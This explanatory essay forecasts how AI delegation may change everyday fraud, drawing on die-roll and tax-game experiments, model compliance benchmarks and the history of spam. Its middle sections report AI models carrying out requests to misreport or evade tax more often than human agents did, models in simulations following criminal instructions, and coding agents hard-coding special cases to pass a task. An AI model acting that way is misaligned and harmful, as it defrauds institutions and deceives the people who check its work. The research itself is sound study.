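# How much AI delegation will increase everyday fraud: forecasts tested against past cases

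## What is being forecast and how past cases can test it

AI delegation means giving an AI system a task, such as filing an insurance claim or a tax return. The principal is the person who gives the instruction, and the agent is the human or machine that carries it out. Everyday fraud is common deception for gain. It covers scams on consumers and the false claims that ordinary people make to tax offices, insurers, employers, shops and schools. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people do ask AI systems to cheat for them and that the systems tend to comply. Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, many organisations have issued surge predictions, which are public forecasts that a new technology will sharply raise fraud.

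A prediction that AI will increase fraud by making deception cheaper and easier to delegate is hard to check unless it specifies how much attempts and losses will rise. Earlier technologies also made deception cheaper or easier. Email made it nearly free to write to a million strangers, and automatic diallers did much the same for phone calls. Electronic filing made it easier for thieves to claim other people's tax refunds. Delegation isn't new either, since both honest and dishonest taxpayers have long used paid preparers, who are agents in the sense above. Records from these cases show what became cheaper or easier and what happened to fraud afterwards, so a forecast about AI can start from them.

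### Professional criminals and ordinary people

Predictions of a surge in fraud often mix two groups of fraudsters. The first is professional criminals who deceive the public full time. They approach thousands of strangers, hide their names and live on the small share who pay. Their costs are wages, phone lines, contact lists and bank accounts that can receive stolen money. AI most directly cuts spending on wages, because it can now hold the conversations with those strangers.

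Ordinary people deceive institutions when they inflate an insurance claim, invent a tax deduction or hand in an essay that a chatbot wrote. The expense deters them less than the effort, the know-how required, the risk of getting caught and the discomfort of lying, and an AI agent might reduce any of these. But a taxpayer files only one return a year, so making lying easier can't increase the number of attempts as much as it can for a gang with a list of phone numbers. The institution also knows who is making the claim and can often check it. Tax offices, for example, rely heavily on third-party reporting, the information that employers and banks send them directly.

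Some fraud has features of both groups. Gangs that file tax returns in stolen names are professionals, but they deceive an institution. Still, evidence about one group transfers poorly to the other. For example, a rise in fake investment schemes is no reason to expect more padded expense claims.

### Why attempts and losses can part ways

Total losses are the product of three quantities:

losses = attempts × success rate × average loss

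The success rate is the share of attempts that get through and produce a payment. Attempts can rise much faster than losses, as an invented example shows. A gang sends 100,000 fraudulent text messages a month. One recipient in 1,000 pays, losing $500, so losses come to $50,000. The gang then hands the writing and sending to an AI system and sends a million messages a month. Phone companies tighten their filters, and the extra numbers belong to people who are less likely to respond, so only 120 people pay. They lose $450 each, which brings losses to $54,000, an increase of 8 per cent from ten times as many attempts.

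Professional fraudsters face a further bottleneck at the cash-out, when they turn a successful deception into money they can spend. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) describes scammers who adopt AI agents but still depend on a limited number of cryptocurrency wallets and mule accounts, which are bank accounts of people recruited, often unwittingly, to pass on stolen money. Once a bank or investigator identifies one of these accounts, the scammer has to replace it at a cost. The paper uses a formal model and simulations, so it gives a reason why fraud attempts might grow faster than losses but doesn't measure how often they do.

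Losses can also grow faster than attempts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, reports in *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) that the number of people aged 60 and over who reported losing money to fraud rose by 59 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the sum they lost rose by 300 per cent, from about $600 million to $2.4 billion. These figures imply that the average reported loss rose from roughly $9,000 to $22,000. Among consumers of all ages, reported losses have risen by nearly 430 per cent since 2020, largely because more people report losing $100,000 or more, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. A forecaster who watched only the number of victims would have missed most of this increase. If AI makes long deceptions easier to sustain, it could raise the average loss without a flood of messages.

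### Measuring the response to a fall in cost

Cost elasticity puts the cases on one scale. It is the percentage change in attempts, or in losses, for each one per cent change in the cost of deceiving. For large changes the usual formula takes natural logarithms:

elasticity = ln(volume after ÷ volume before) ÷ ln(cost after ÷ cost before)

Suppose the gang's cost per message fell from 10 cents to half a cent. The elasticity of attempts is ln(1,000,000 ÷ 100,000) ÷ ln(0.5 ÷ 10), which is 2.303 ÷ −2.996, or −0.77. For losses it is ln(54,000 ÷ 50,000) ÷ ln(0.5 ÷ 10), or about −0.03. The minus signs mean that attempts and losses rise as cost falls. Each halving of the cost multiplies attempts by about 1.7 and adds about 2 per cent to losses. Plain percentages would mislead here because a cost cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, while attempts can rise by any amount.

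The forecast depends heavily on which cost goes into the formula. If writing and sending messages make up a tenth of what a gang spends on each victim, and AI makes both free, the full cost of the fraud falls by only 10 per cent. With a loss elasticity of −1, measured against full cost, losses would rise by about 11 per cent. A forecast based only on the cost of messages, which falls to zero, could be almost anything.

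The formula also attributes the whole change in volume to the change in cost, including any change that would have happened anyway. The result depends on the date of the "after" figure, because filters, checks, laws and enforcement (the detection response) take time to work. The detection lag is the time between a rise in fraud and the point at which these measures reduce losses. An elasticity measured in the middle of that lag will look alarming compared with one measured five years later.

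### Choosing the cases

A reference class is the set of past cases judged similar enough to base a forecast on. The base rate is what usually happened in that class, such as how often fraud surged or how much losses typically rose. Forecasters use base rates to check their reasoning about mechanisms, because it is easy to tell a plausible story about why nearly any new technology must make fraud surge.

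AI fits several classes at once. It resembles email and automated calling as a cheap way to reach strangers. For institutions that pay first and check later, the closest comparison may be electronic tax filing, and for ordinary people who let an agent fill in the form, it may be paid tax preparers. The choice of class can determine the forecast before any reasoning about AI begins. If AI cuts the relevant cost to a tenth, a class with a loss elasticity of −0.03 implies losses about 7 per cent higher, while a class with −0.77 implies losses nearly six times as high.

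No formula picks the right class of past cases. It helps to decide what makes cases similar before looking at their outcomes: what the technology made easier, who pays, how soon the payer can check, and whether difficulty cashing out limits the fraudster. Choosing cases from memory is unreliable because people write about the technologies that fraudsters exploited and forget those that made lying easier with little effect. A collection of famous cases therefore tends to overrepresent surges in fraud.

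The comparison should also include the trend before the technology arrived. Older Americans' reported fraud losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $1.6 billion in 2022 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*), and chatbots reached the public only at the very end of 2022. A forecast of rising fraud is about AI only to the extent that the predicted rise exceeds this kind of growth.

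### What fraud figures measure

Every elasticity rests on someone's count of fraud, and there are three main ways to count: reports to authorities, surveys and audits.

Reports understate fraud because most victims never file one, and the gap can be very large, though nobody knows its size. The FTC received reports of about $12.8 billion in fraud losses for 2024 and then estimated the true total in two ways. It used a study that compared customer records from companies in nine of its enforcement cases with its complaint database. About 2.0 per cent of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 per cent had in cases where it was higher. Dividing the reported losses by these rates gives the higher estimate. The lower estimate uses the same rates for losses under $10,000 but assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report.

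| Size of loss | Reported, 2024 | Estimate if 6.7% of all losses of $1,000 or more reach the FTC | Estimate if every loss of $10,000 or more reaches the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15bn | $7.7bn | $7.7bn |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79bn | $11.8bn | $11.8bn |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8bn | about $176bn | $11.8bn |
| All losses | $12.8bn | $195.9bn | $31.3bn |

All of the difference between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion comes from the row for losses of $10,000 or more. Those losses came from 13 per cent of the people who reported losing money and made up 93 per cent of the dollars, yet none of the nine cases had an average loss that large. The higher estimate therefore applies a reporting rate to losses outside the range of the data used to calculate it. The lower estimate assumes that nobody who loses that much stays silent out of shame, which is also hard to believe, and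 the FTC calls that estimate very conservative.

News coverage tends to omit the range. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives the FTC's estimate of real losses in 2024 as close to $200 billion, without the lower figure. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that online scams and crimes cost at least $119 billion that year, compared with $12.5 billion that consumers reported to the FTC and $16.6 billion that consumers and businesses reported to the FBI. Comparing one year's reported total with a later year's total adjusted for underreporting can suggest a surge even when fraud has not increased.

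Underreporting distorts elasticities less than these gaps suggest. The formula uses the ratio of two volumes, so the fraction of victims who report cancels out if it is the same in both years. But if it rises from 5 to 7 per cent, reports go up by 40 per cent with no additional fraud. This is a practical concern. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that redesigning its reporting website to make the form easier to use substantially increased the number of reports. Reports are also a weak measure of attempts, since few people report a message they deleted.

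Surveys don't depend on victims coming forward, but they tend to overestimate fraud. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, every dollar claimed is multiplied by 200,000. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Nothing offsets an exaggerated claim, because no one can report a loss below zero. Because fraud is rare, a small number of false reports can also distort the count. If 1 per cent of people are victims and another 1 per cent invent a loss, half of the reported cases may be false.

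This has happened in real surveys. The FTC's estimates of identity theft were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. In the 2006 survey, which reached nearly 5,000 people, the analysts discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion. Had they kept them, the 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, in line with the other two years, and identity theft would not have appeared to collapse and recover. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the cybercrime surveys of their day deserve "no faith whatever".

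That verdict applies most strongly to dollar totals. A question about whether something happened counts every respondent equally, so one wild answer has little effect, although lying and an unrepresentative sample still distort the result. The question's wording also matters. In a poll that Fortune cites, three in ten Americans said they had lost money or information to scams. That figure covers a lifetime and counts stolen passwords together with stolen savings, so it cannot serve as a yearly rate.

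Florêncio and Herley suggest checking any loss figure by dividing the mean by the median. The higher the ratio, the more a few large losses dominate the total. The ratio is about 4 for wealth in the United States, and it was 9.7 for the complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre that they examined. For older adults' reports to the FTC in 2024, with a mean near $22,000 and a median of $900, it is about 24. False claims distort totals based on reports less than totals based on surveys, because a false report is counted once rather than multiplied by 200,000. Adjusting for underreporting also multiplies reported losses, but by much less, since at a reporting rate of 6.7 per cent each reported dollar counts as about fifteen.

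Audits matter most for measuring fraud committed by ordinary people. A consumer who loses savings eventually notices, but an insurer that pays an inflated claim may never find out, so it cannot report the fraud or mention it in a survey. Auditors check individual claims or tax returns against records. When they choose the sample at random, they can estimate the amount of false claiming in the whole population. They miss income that left no paper trail, which lowers the estimate, and they often cannot tell a lie from a mistake, which raises a count of "fraud". Audits aimed at suspicious claims find a high rate of falsehood, which is little guide to the rate among other claims. Random audits are slow and expensive, and few institutions outside taxation and public benefits publish results from them.

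## Experiments on cheating through an AI system

The main experimental evidence that AI delegation makes ordinary people less honest comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, September 2025), which covers 13 experiments in four main studies. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people join studies for pay, and aimed for samples that resembled the US population.

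In the most striking result, honesty was 95 per cent among people who did a small task themselves and about 15 per cent among people who handed it to a machine by setting a dial. Other results in the same paper suggest a much smaller effect, and some of them come from conditions closer to how people use chatbots.

### Ten die rolls and 25 cents

The die-roll task is a standard measure of cheating. A participant sees a die roll, reports it, and earns the reported number in cents, with no penalty for a false report. In these experiments, every participant saw the same ten rolls on a screen and reported each one. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents.

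In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program do it. Of those three, one instructed the program by writing rules, another by choosing example data to train it on, and the third by setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Study 2 repeated this with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated behaved much like the people who delegated in study 1.

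| How people reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Typed them in themselves | All ten reports match the rolls | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each face of the die | Every rule gives the true number | about 75% |
| Chose example data for training | The honest set, one of three on offer | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | The accuracy end, one of seven positions | about 15% |

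The dial result should be interpreted cautiously because six of the seven positions count as cheating. The program converted the setting into a target between 35 and 60 cents, so if the positions are evenly spaced, moving the dial one position away from accuracy is worth about 4 cents. A person who set the dial at random would count as honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

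Random choice can't fully explain the result, because it would put only one person in seven at the maximum-profit end of the dial. The Max Planck Society reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose that end. The result also held when the researchers changed the dial's labels. Still, the 85 per cent cheating rate includes people who picked a middle setting, and some of them may have been compromising between two goals that the experimenters had offered them, without deciding to lie.

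The gap is probably also wider because the people who reported for themselves saw their rolls on a computer screen. Köbis and colleagues note that people report more honestly this way than when they roll a die in private, so more of this group would probably have cheated with private dice.

### Moral cost and deniability

The researchers explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest or looking dishonest to others. Someone who writes a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a one has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has plausible deniability, because they can benefit from the lie and still claim that the machine chose the method. Cheating rose across the four groups as the instructions became vaguer, which fits this explanation.

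Some of the paper's results fit less neatly. Honesty fell by 20 points among people who wrote rules, even though they couldn't plausibly deny what they had asked for, and the researchers hadn't anticipated this. They also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern. They had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they got. If many people had wanted deniability, more should have delegated with the dial than with the rules. A vague interface seems to encourage cheating among people who happen to use it more than it attracts people who already want to cheat.

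Deniability in front of other people may also be weak. In the experiments of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers judged cases in which a team's work had a bad moral outcome, and held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human. Those cases involved mistakes at work, not deliberate fraud, but if tax inspectors and insurers reason the same way, blaming the software will ease only the claimant's own conscience and will be a poor excuse to others.

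Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave more prosocially in a game where a group must contribute enough money to prevent a shared loss. A person who programs an agent for that game has to choose a policy in advance, which may favour cooperation. The die-roll task differs from this game in having no partner and no shared loss.

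### Written instructions

In study 3, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, as people usually do with a chatbot, instead of using a dial. Each reported ten die rolls personally, wrote an instruction for a chatbot and wrote another for a human agent. They knew that one of the three, picked at random, would determine their pay. Afterwards they stated which numbers they had wanted the agent to report.

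By that measure, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among the people who wrote rules. Human raters put the share at 40 per cent, mainly because they saw partial cheating more often than the writers admitted to it. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. Although participants could be as vague as they liked, the share of requests for cheating was far below the 85 per cent in the dial group. For today's chatbots, 25 to 40 per cent is a better starting point than 85 per cent.

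Study 4 replaced the dice with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. They paid a 35 per cent tax on whatever they declared, with the proceeds going to the Red Cross, and kept all undeclared income. Again, each person declared income personally and also wrote instructions for a chatbot and for a human. The researchers removed suspected bots and 257 people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task, which left 695 participants.

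Here Köbis and colleagues did find a difference. On average, people wanted the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, compared with 85.0 per cent for the human agent. The undeclared share therefore rose from 15.0 to 17.1 per cent, an increase of about one seventh. They point out that a tax office would notice a change of that size across a whole population, but it is much smaller than the fall in honesty from 95 to 15 per cent. They conclude that people ask machines for more cheating than they commit themselves, though not necessarily for more than they ask of other people. Which comparison matters depends on whether taxpayers currently prepare their own returns or pay someone else to do it.

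The amount of cheating also depends on how many people delegate. In study 2, 99 of the 200 people who could use the dial did so. If 85 per cent of them cheated, and those who kept the task were as honest as the control group, about 45 per cent of the whole group cheated. The same calculation for written rules gives about 16 per cent.

After trying every option, 74 per cent of participants in both study 3 and study 4 said they would rather do the task themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. Participants in the economic games of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* were also reluctant to delegate. They handed over about 41 per cent of their decisions to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, when their partners couldn't tell whether they had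 done so.

This reluctance may not hold outside the laboratory. Typing ten numbers takes hardly more effort than telling a chatbot how to type them, but a tax return or a long insurance claim takes real work. Many people would delegate it just to avoid that work, with no thought of cheating, and would then face whatever temptation to cheat the interface creates.

### Refusals by human and machine agents

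The larger gap between humans and machines was among the agents. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and 869 for the tax game, and gave the same instructions to LLMs. They paid the people a bonus for matching what the principal had wanted. When a principal asked for honest reporting, nearly all human and LLM agents complied. They differed when a principal asked for full cheating, meaning all sixes or no declared income. The Max Planck Society quotes one such request that ended with "please cheat for the maximum".

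Human agents carried out 42 per cent of these requests in the die-roll task and 26 per cent in the tax game. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, carried out 93 and 61 per cent. Three other models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also complied more often than people did. Many of the humans gave up part of their bonus to report honestly. The gap remained when the researchers gave the machines the instructions written for humans and gave the humans those written for machines, so the wording of the requests doesn't explain it.

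Multiplying the share of principals who request full cheating by the rate at which agents comply gives a rough estimate of how much would take place. In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 principals (14 per cent) asked the machine for full cheating. At the compliance rates above, that gives about 13 cases per 100 principals with GPT-4 as the agent and about 6 with a human. In the tax game, 76 of 695 principals asked for it, which gives about 7 cases per 100 with GPT-4 and 3 with a human. Replacing a human agent with one of these models therefore slightly more than doubles full cheating, even if principals ask for no more of it.

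That calculation assumes that principals must take whichever human they get, as they did in the experiment. Outside the experiment, they can look for a willing one. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment in which people who had to choose an agent to divide money for them tended to pick the one who gave least away. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, principals could look at agents' past reports before choosing. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. So human refusals probably prevent less fraud than the compliance rates suggest, because a determined cheat can ask somebody else. Refusals matter more for people who would cheat if it were easy but wouldn't look for an accomplice.

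The researchers also tried to make the models refuse by adding guardrail messages. One version was a general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity". Another stated that misreporting the die roll is dishonest, and a third prohibited it. They placed each message either in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the user doesn't see) or at the end of the user's request.

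- In the die-roll task GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The three newer models kept complying in most cases unless the flat prohibition stood at the end of the user's request.
- In the tax game the models complied less to begin with, and any of the three messages at the end of the request made them mostly honest, except for Llama 3.3. The prohibition in that position again worked best.

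The researchers find this discouraging because nobody can write a separate prohibition for every task people might give a general-purpose chatbot. A dishonest user won't add one either. This is less of a problem for a product with a single purpose. A company that sells an assistant for tax returns or expense claims knows what its users will be doing and can automatically attach the relevant prohibition to every request.

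### Tests of newer models

The newest of the four models dates from December 2024, and developers have since replaced all of them. The closest evidence on later models comes from differently designed tests, and the results vary widely.

In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used Chinese and American court judgments to write 5,747 requests for help with 269 types of offence. GPT-4o avoided giving help in about 57 per cent of cases in both countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, avoided it in 82 per cent of the Chinese cases and 67 per cent of the American ones. The models helped more readily with common, less extreme offences such as illegal gambling than with violent crimes, which suggests they may also help readily with everyday fraud. But they were more careful about crimes against people and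 property than about crimes against the interests of society.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) found much lower rates of help when it tested models on requests to get around a rule. Models gave usable advice in 4.2 per cent of the control cases, where nothing was wrong with the rule, and in 24.6 per cent of the cases where the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

Results from simulations look different. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 16 models acted for a company under instructions to protect its profits, and 12 of them followed criminal instructions at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four that resisted, but a model of the same name complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, so a model's compliance in one setting is a poor guide to its compliance in another. In the simulated social platform of *When AI Agents Collude Online*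 (2025), where the models chose their moves from a fixed list, the most cautious model refused to take part in fraud 0.3 per cent of the time.

Compliance rates most likely vary between these tests because the models were given different tasks. Models often refuse when a user openly asks for advice on breaking a real rule, but they refuse much less often when they only have to supply the next number or move in what looks like a game. Claiming a few extra miles of business travel partly resembles both tasks, so these tests leave a wide range of possible compliance rates for such requests.

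*SciIntBench* (2026) tested requests for help with research misconduct and found that models refused less often as the requests became more covert. Hinting at cheating instead of asking for it outright may therefore make a model more likely to help, as well as easing the person's conscience.

In many everyday frauds, the AI agent has no basis for refusing because it lacks the true figures. The models in the experiments of Köbis and colleagues were given the true die rolls and the true income. A chatbot that fills in an expense claim usually has only what the user types, so the user can enter a false mileage and no guardrail message will catch it. But the user then has to state the lie outright and bears its full moral burden, much like the participants who wrote rules, three quarters of whom stayed honest.

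In the remaining case, the user asks for the largest possible refund and the agent invents deductions without being asked. Software with a vague goal can behave this way. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms that pursued profit by urging drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing. In a coding task described in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), some AI agents cheated by hard-coding a special case, and a few defended this as their team's normal practice. An agent that invented deductions would produce false tax returns for people who never decided to cheat.

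### From cents to real claims

The case for taking such small experiments seriously depends on studies that compare the same people's behaviour inside and outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which cheating in the die-roll task predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with the researchers, also lists skipping work.

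This is good evidence that people who cheat for a few cents in the task are also more likely to cheat elsewhere. It doesn't show that cheating is as common elsewhere as it is in the task. If 85 per cent of people move a dial away from accuracy, that is no reason to expect 85 per cent of taxpayers to lie. A forecast about AI delegation also depends on whether a change of interface that alters behaviour in the game alters real fraud by a similar amount, and these studies don't test that.

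The change will probably be smaller in practice than in the experiments. Nobody in the experiments risked an audit, a fine or a job, so conscience was almost the only thing holding people back. Real claimants also risk getting caught, even if they delegate. Third-party reporting exposes a false wage figure whether a person or a machine entered it. Any effect of AI delegation should therefore be largest where nobody can check the claim, as with cash income or the value of a stolen bicycle.

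The experiments offered only small sums, so they can't show whether larger ones would lead to more or less cheating. A gain of $2,000 is more tempting than one of 25 cents, but lying for that much is also harder to excuse and has worse consequences if discovered. The experiments mainly varied how the lie felt and who carried it out. They didn't vary the price or effort of deceiving in a way that would show how much cheating increases when either falls.

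Some researchers have made predictions about society directly from these results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the experiments and concludes that dishonest behaviour "will most likely increase" as people use more artificial delegates. Köbis and colleagues themselves write that easier delegation "may fuel a surge in unethical behaviour". They argue that even if people ask machines for no more cheating than they ask of humans, total cheating will rise because people will delegate more often.

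The last step holds only if the delegated cheating would not have happened without AI. If someone who has padded his mileage claims for years starts having a chatbot do it, cheating through AI increases but total cheating doesn't. The total rises if people who used to be honest start cheating because they can delegate it, or if an AI system complies where a human would have refused. The experiments suggest that both can happen, but they can't show how often either does among people making real claims.

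Delegating to a machine might discourage some fraud, because it may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, as Köbis and colleagues acknowledge. A typed request to hide income can stay in a chat history that an investigator may later ask for, whereas a conversation with an accountant leaves no written record.

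## Email spam: almost free messages, small revenues

Unlike the die-roll experiments, email changed what deception costs, cutting it to almost nothing within a few years.

Spam is unsolicited bulk email. Two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, made the idea famous in April 1994, when they advertised their help with the US green card lottery on thousands of Usenet discussion groups. By 1995 others were selling bulk email as a service. In the findings of the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the US Congress put spam at more than half of all email, up from 7 per cent in 2001. That is a rise from about 8 spam messages for every 100 ordinary emails to more than 100 in two years. By around 2010 security companies were classifying nearly nine in every ten emails as spam.

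Much spam isn't strictly fraud. The best-studied kind advertised unlicensed pharmacies, and the pills people bought usually arrived. But spammers also send advance-fee scams, malicious software and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. All these senders face the same costs and filters, so pharmacy spam is a fair guide to the effects of cheap messaging.

### What it costs to reach a thousand strangers

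The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley compared advertising methods by price in *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Their figures give the break-even conversion rate, the share of messages that must produce a payment for the sender to cover costs:

break-even conversion rate = cost per message ÷ profit per sale

At a profit of $50 a sale, it works out as follows.

| Method | Cost per thousand messages | Break-even conversion rate | Sales needed |
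|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mail by post | $250 to $1,000 | 0.5% to 2% | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 |
| Telemarketing | $50 to $250 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| Spam through a botnet | about $0.03 | 0.00006% | 1 in 1.7 million |

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control without the owners' knowledge. The owners pay for the electricity and internet connection, which is why a thousand messages can cost a spammer three cents.

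Postal advertisers need a well-targeted mailing list, because a letter to someone who will never buy wastes at least 25 cents. An extra email costs almost nothing, so spammers have little reason to leave out any address. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), the perverse result is that sending as much as possible is likely to maximise profit. The low price of sending was therefore enough to predict an enormous rise in attempts. Revenue also depends on how many people buy, which nobody outside the business had measured for the first fourteen years.

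### 350 million emails and 28 sales

The best-known figure before 2008 for how often spam led to a sale came from a newspaper investigation of one man, the "Buffalo Spammer", who had reportedly made one sale for every 2,800 messages advertising a herbal stimulant. Kanich and colleagues wanted to measure the rate properly. That would have required sending spam themselves, so they found a way to study spam sent by someone else.

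The researchers chose Storm, a large botnet at the time. Its master servers sent orders through infected machines called proxies to other infected machines, called workers, which sent the spam. Each worker collected a message template, a list of addresses and a list of web links. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which then served as proxies. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers' software replaced links to Storm's pharmacy with links to a copy they had built. This did not increase the amount of spam anyone received, because the workers would have sent the messages anyway.

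Visitors to the copied shop could fill a basket. If they clicked the checkout button, they got an error message and the researchers counted a sale. The researchers excluded visits by the automated programs that security companies use to inspect links in spam. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that workers had orders to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
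| Emails that a receiving mail server accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. With only 28 sales, chance could have produced anything from about 19 to 40, so the underlying rate was between one in 9 million and one in 19 million. The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products.

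The eight proxies handled about 1.5 per cent of Storm's workers. Scaling up to the whole botnet suggests that the pharmacy campaign took in roughly $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active, which would be about $3.5 million for a year of continuous sending. Joshua Corman of IBM had been widely quoted as claiming that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". Even $1 million a day would be about a hundred times the pharmacy campaign's estimated revenue.

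Profit was smaller still. Pharmacies usually split revenue about equally with the spammers who brought in customers, so the sender would have received about $1,400 from these emails. Sending them would have cost more than $25,000 at the retail price of the time, a little under $80 per million messages, and about $10,400 at Rao and Reiley's lower rate. By the figures in the table of advertising costs, Storm needed one sale per 1.7 million emails to break even and made one per 12.4 million.

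Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues think its owners ran the campaign themselves instead of renting out the botnet, so their main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers. Their evidence is that the pharmacy spam went to nearly the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm itself, which only the owners had reason to send. If they are right, anyone who had to rent a botnet would have lost money on this campaign, and a modest improvement in filters could have hurt even the owners.

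Those other emails invited people to download a program to view a joke or an electronic postcard, and the researchers replaced Storm's infection with a harmless file. About one message in 229,000 led someone to run the file, 54 times the rate for pharmacy sales. People were far more willing to click on something free than to pay, but the spammers still had to find a way to make money from an infected computer.

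Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their conversion rates in other contexts. They had one botnet, one season and two kinds of bait.

### Revenue, social cost and two failed predictions

Rao and Reiley estimate that spammers and the merchants behind them took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Other evidence points to the same order of magnitude. By one estimate, 120 billion spam messages went out every day in 2008. If each had earned as much as a Storm pharmacy email, the yearly total would have been about $340 million, though Kanich and colleagues advise against this kind of extrapolation. Leaked databases from three of the largest pharmacy programmes recorded about $185 million in sales over several years.

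The cost to everybody else was much higher. Rao and Reiley put it at almost $20 billion a year for American firms and consumers alone, counting the time people spend on unwanted mail and the money firms spend on servers and filters. That is $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio must be higher, because this figure compares American costs with worldwide revenue. They put the ratio for car theft at between 7 and 30.

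Ferris Research, a market research firm, estimated that spam cost $130 billion worldwide in 2009, including $42 billion in the United States. The American figure is about twice Rao and Reiley's. The press and the security industry often repeated Ferris's figures. Such estimates depend heavily on how much time workers are assumed to lose to spam. If 100 million office workers lose ten seconds each working day and an hour of their time is worth $30, the annual cost is about $2 billion, and every further ten seconds adds another $2 billion. Nobody has measured the time lost well enough to show which estimate is closer.

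More importantly for a forecast of fraud, neither figure measures money taken from victims. Reading the Ferris estimate as fraud losses would overstate the spammers' worldwide revenue by a factor of 650.

Some forecasters at the time were too pessimistic about spam, and others were too optimistic. In 2003 Orson Swindle, a commissioner at the FTC, warned that spam was about to kill email, the internet's most successful application. In January 2004 Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum that spam would be solved within two years, partly by making senders spend money or computing time on each message. Email survived, and almost nobody pays to send it. Spam still made up 44.99 per cent of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Swindle extrapolated from the number of messages sent and did not foresee that most spam would stop reaching anyone. Gates expected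 spam to be stopped at the source, but the improvement came at the receiving end.

### Blacklists and learned filters

In the late 1990s, mail administrators started fighting spam with blacklists, which are shared lists of internet addresses that have sent it. A mail server that checks a blacklist can refuse a message before receiving its contents. Spammers had been sending from a few machines of their own, which were easy to list, so they moved to botnets with thousands of addresses.

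Blacklists covered Storm's workers surprisingly well. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 of the workers against one large blacklist and found that 81 per cent appeared on it at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, typically more than four days before. For those listed later, the median delay was an hour and a half. But a blacklist protects only the mail systems that use it, and many small systems seemed to have no effective defence.

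Learned filters came into wide use from about 2002. They count how often each word occurs in mail that users have marked as spam and in mail they have kept, rather than following hand-written rules. If a drug's name appears in 5 per cent of spam and 0.01 per cent of ordinary mail, its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 500. The filter adjusts the odds in the same way for other words and diverts the message if the final odds are high enough. Spammers responded by varying the text. Storm's templates contained slots that each worker bot filled with random words and subject lines, so that no two messages were identical.

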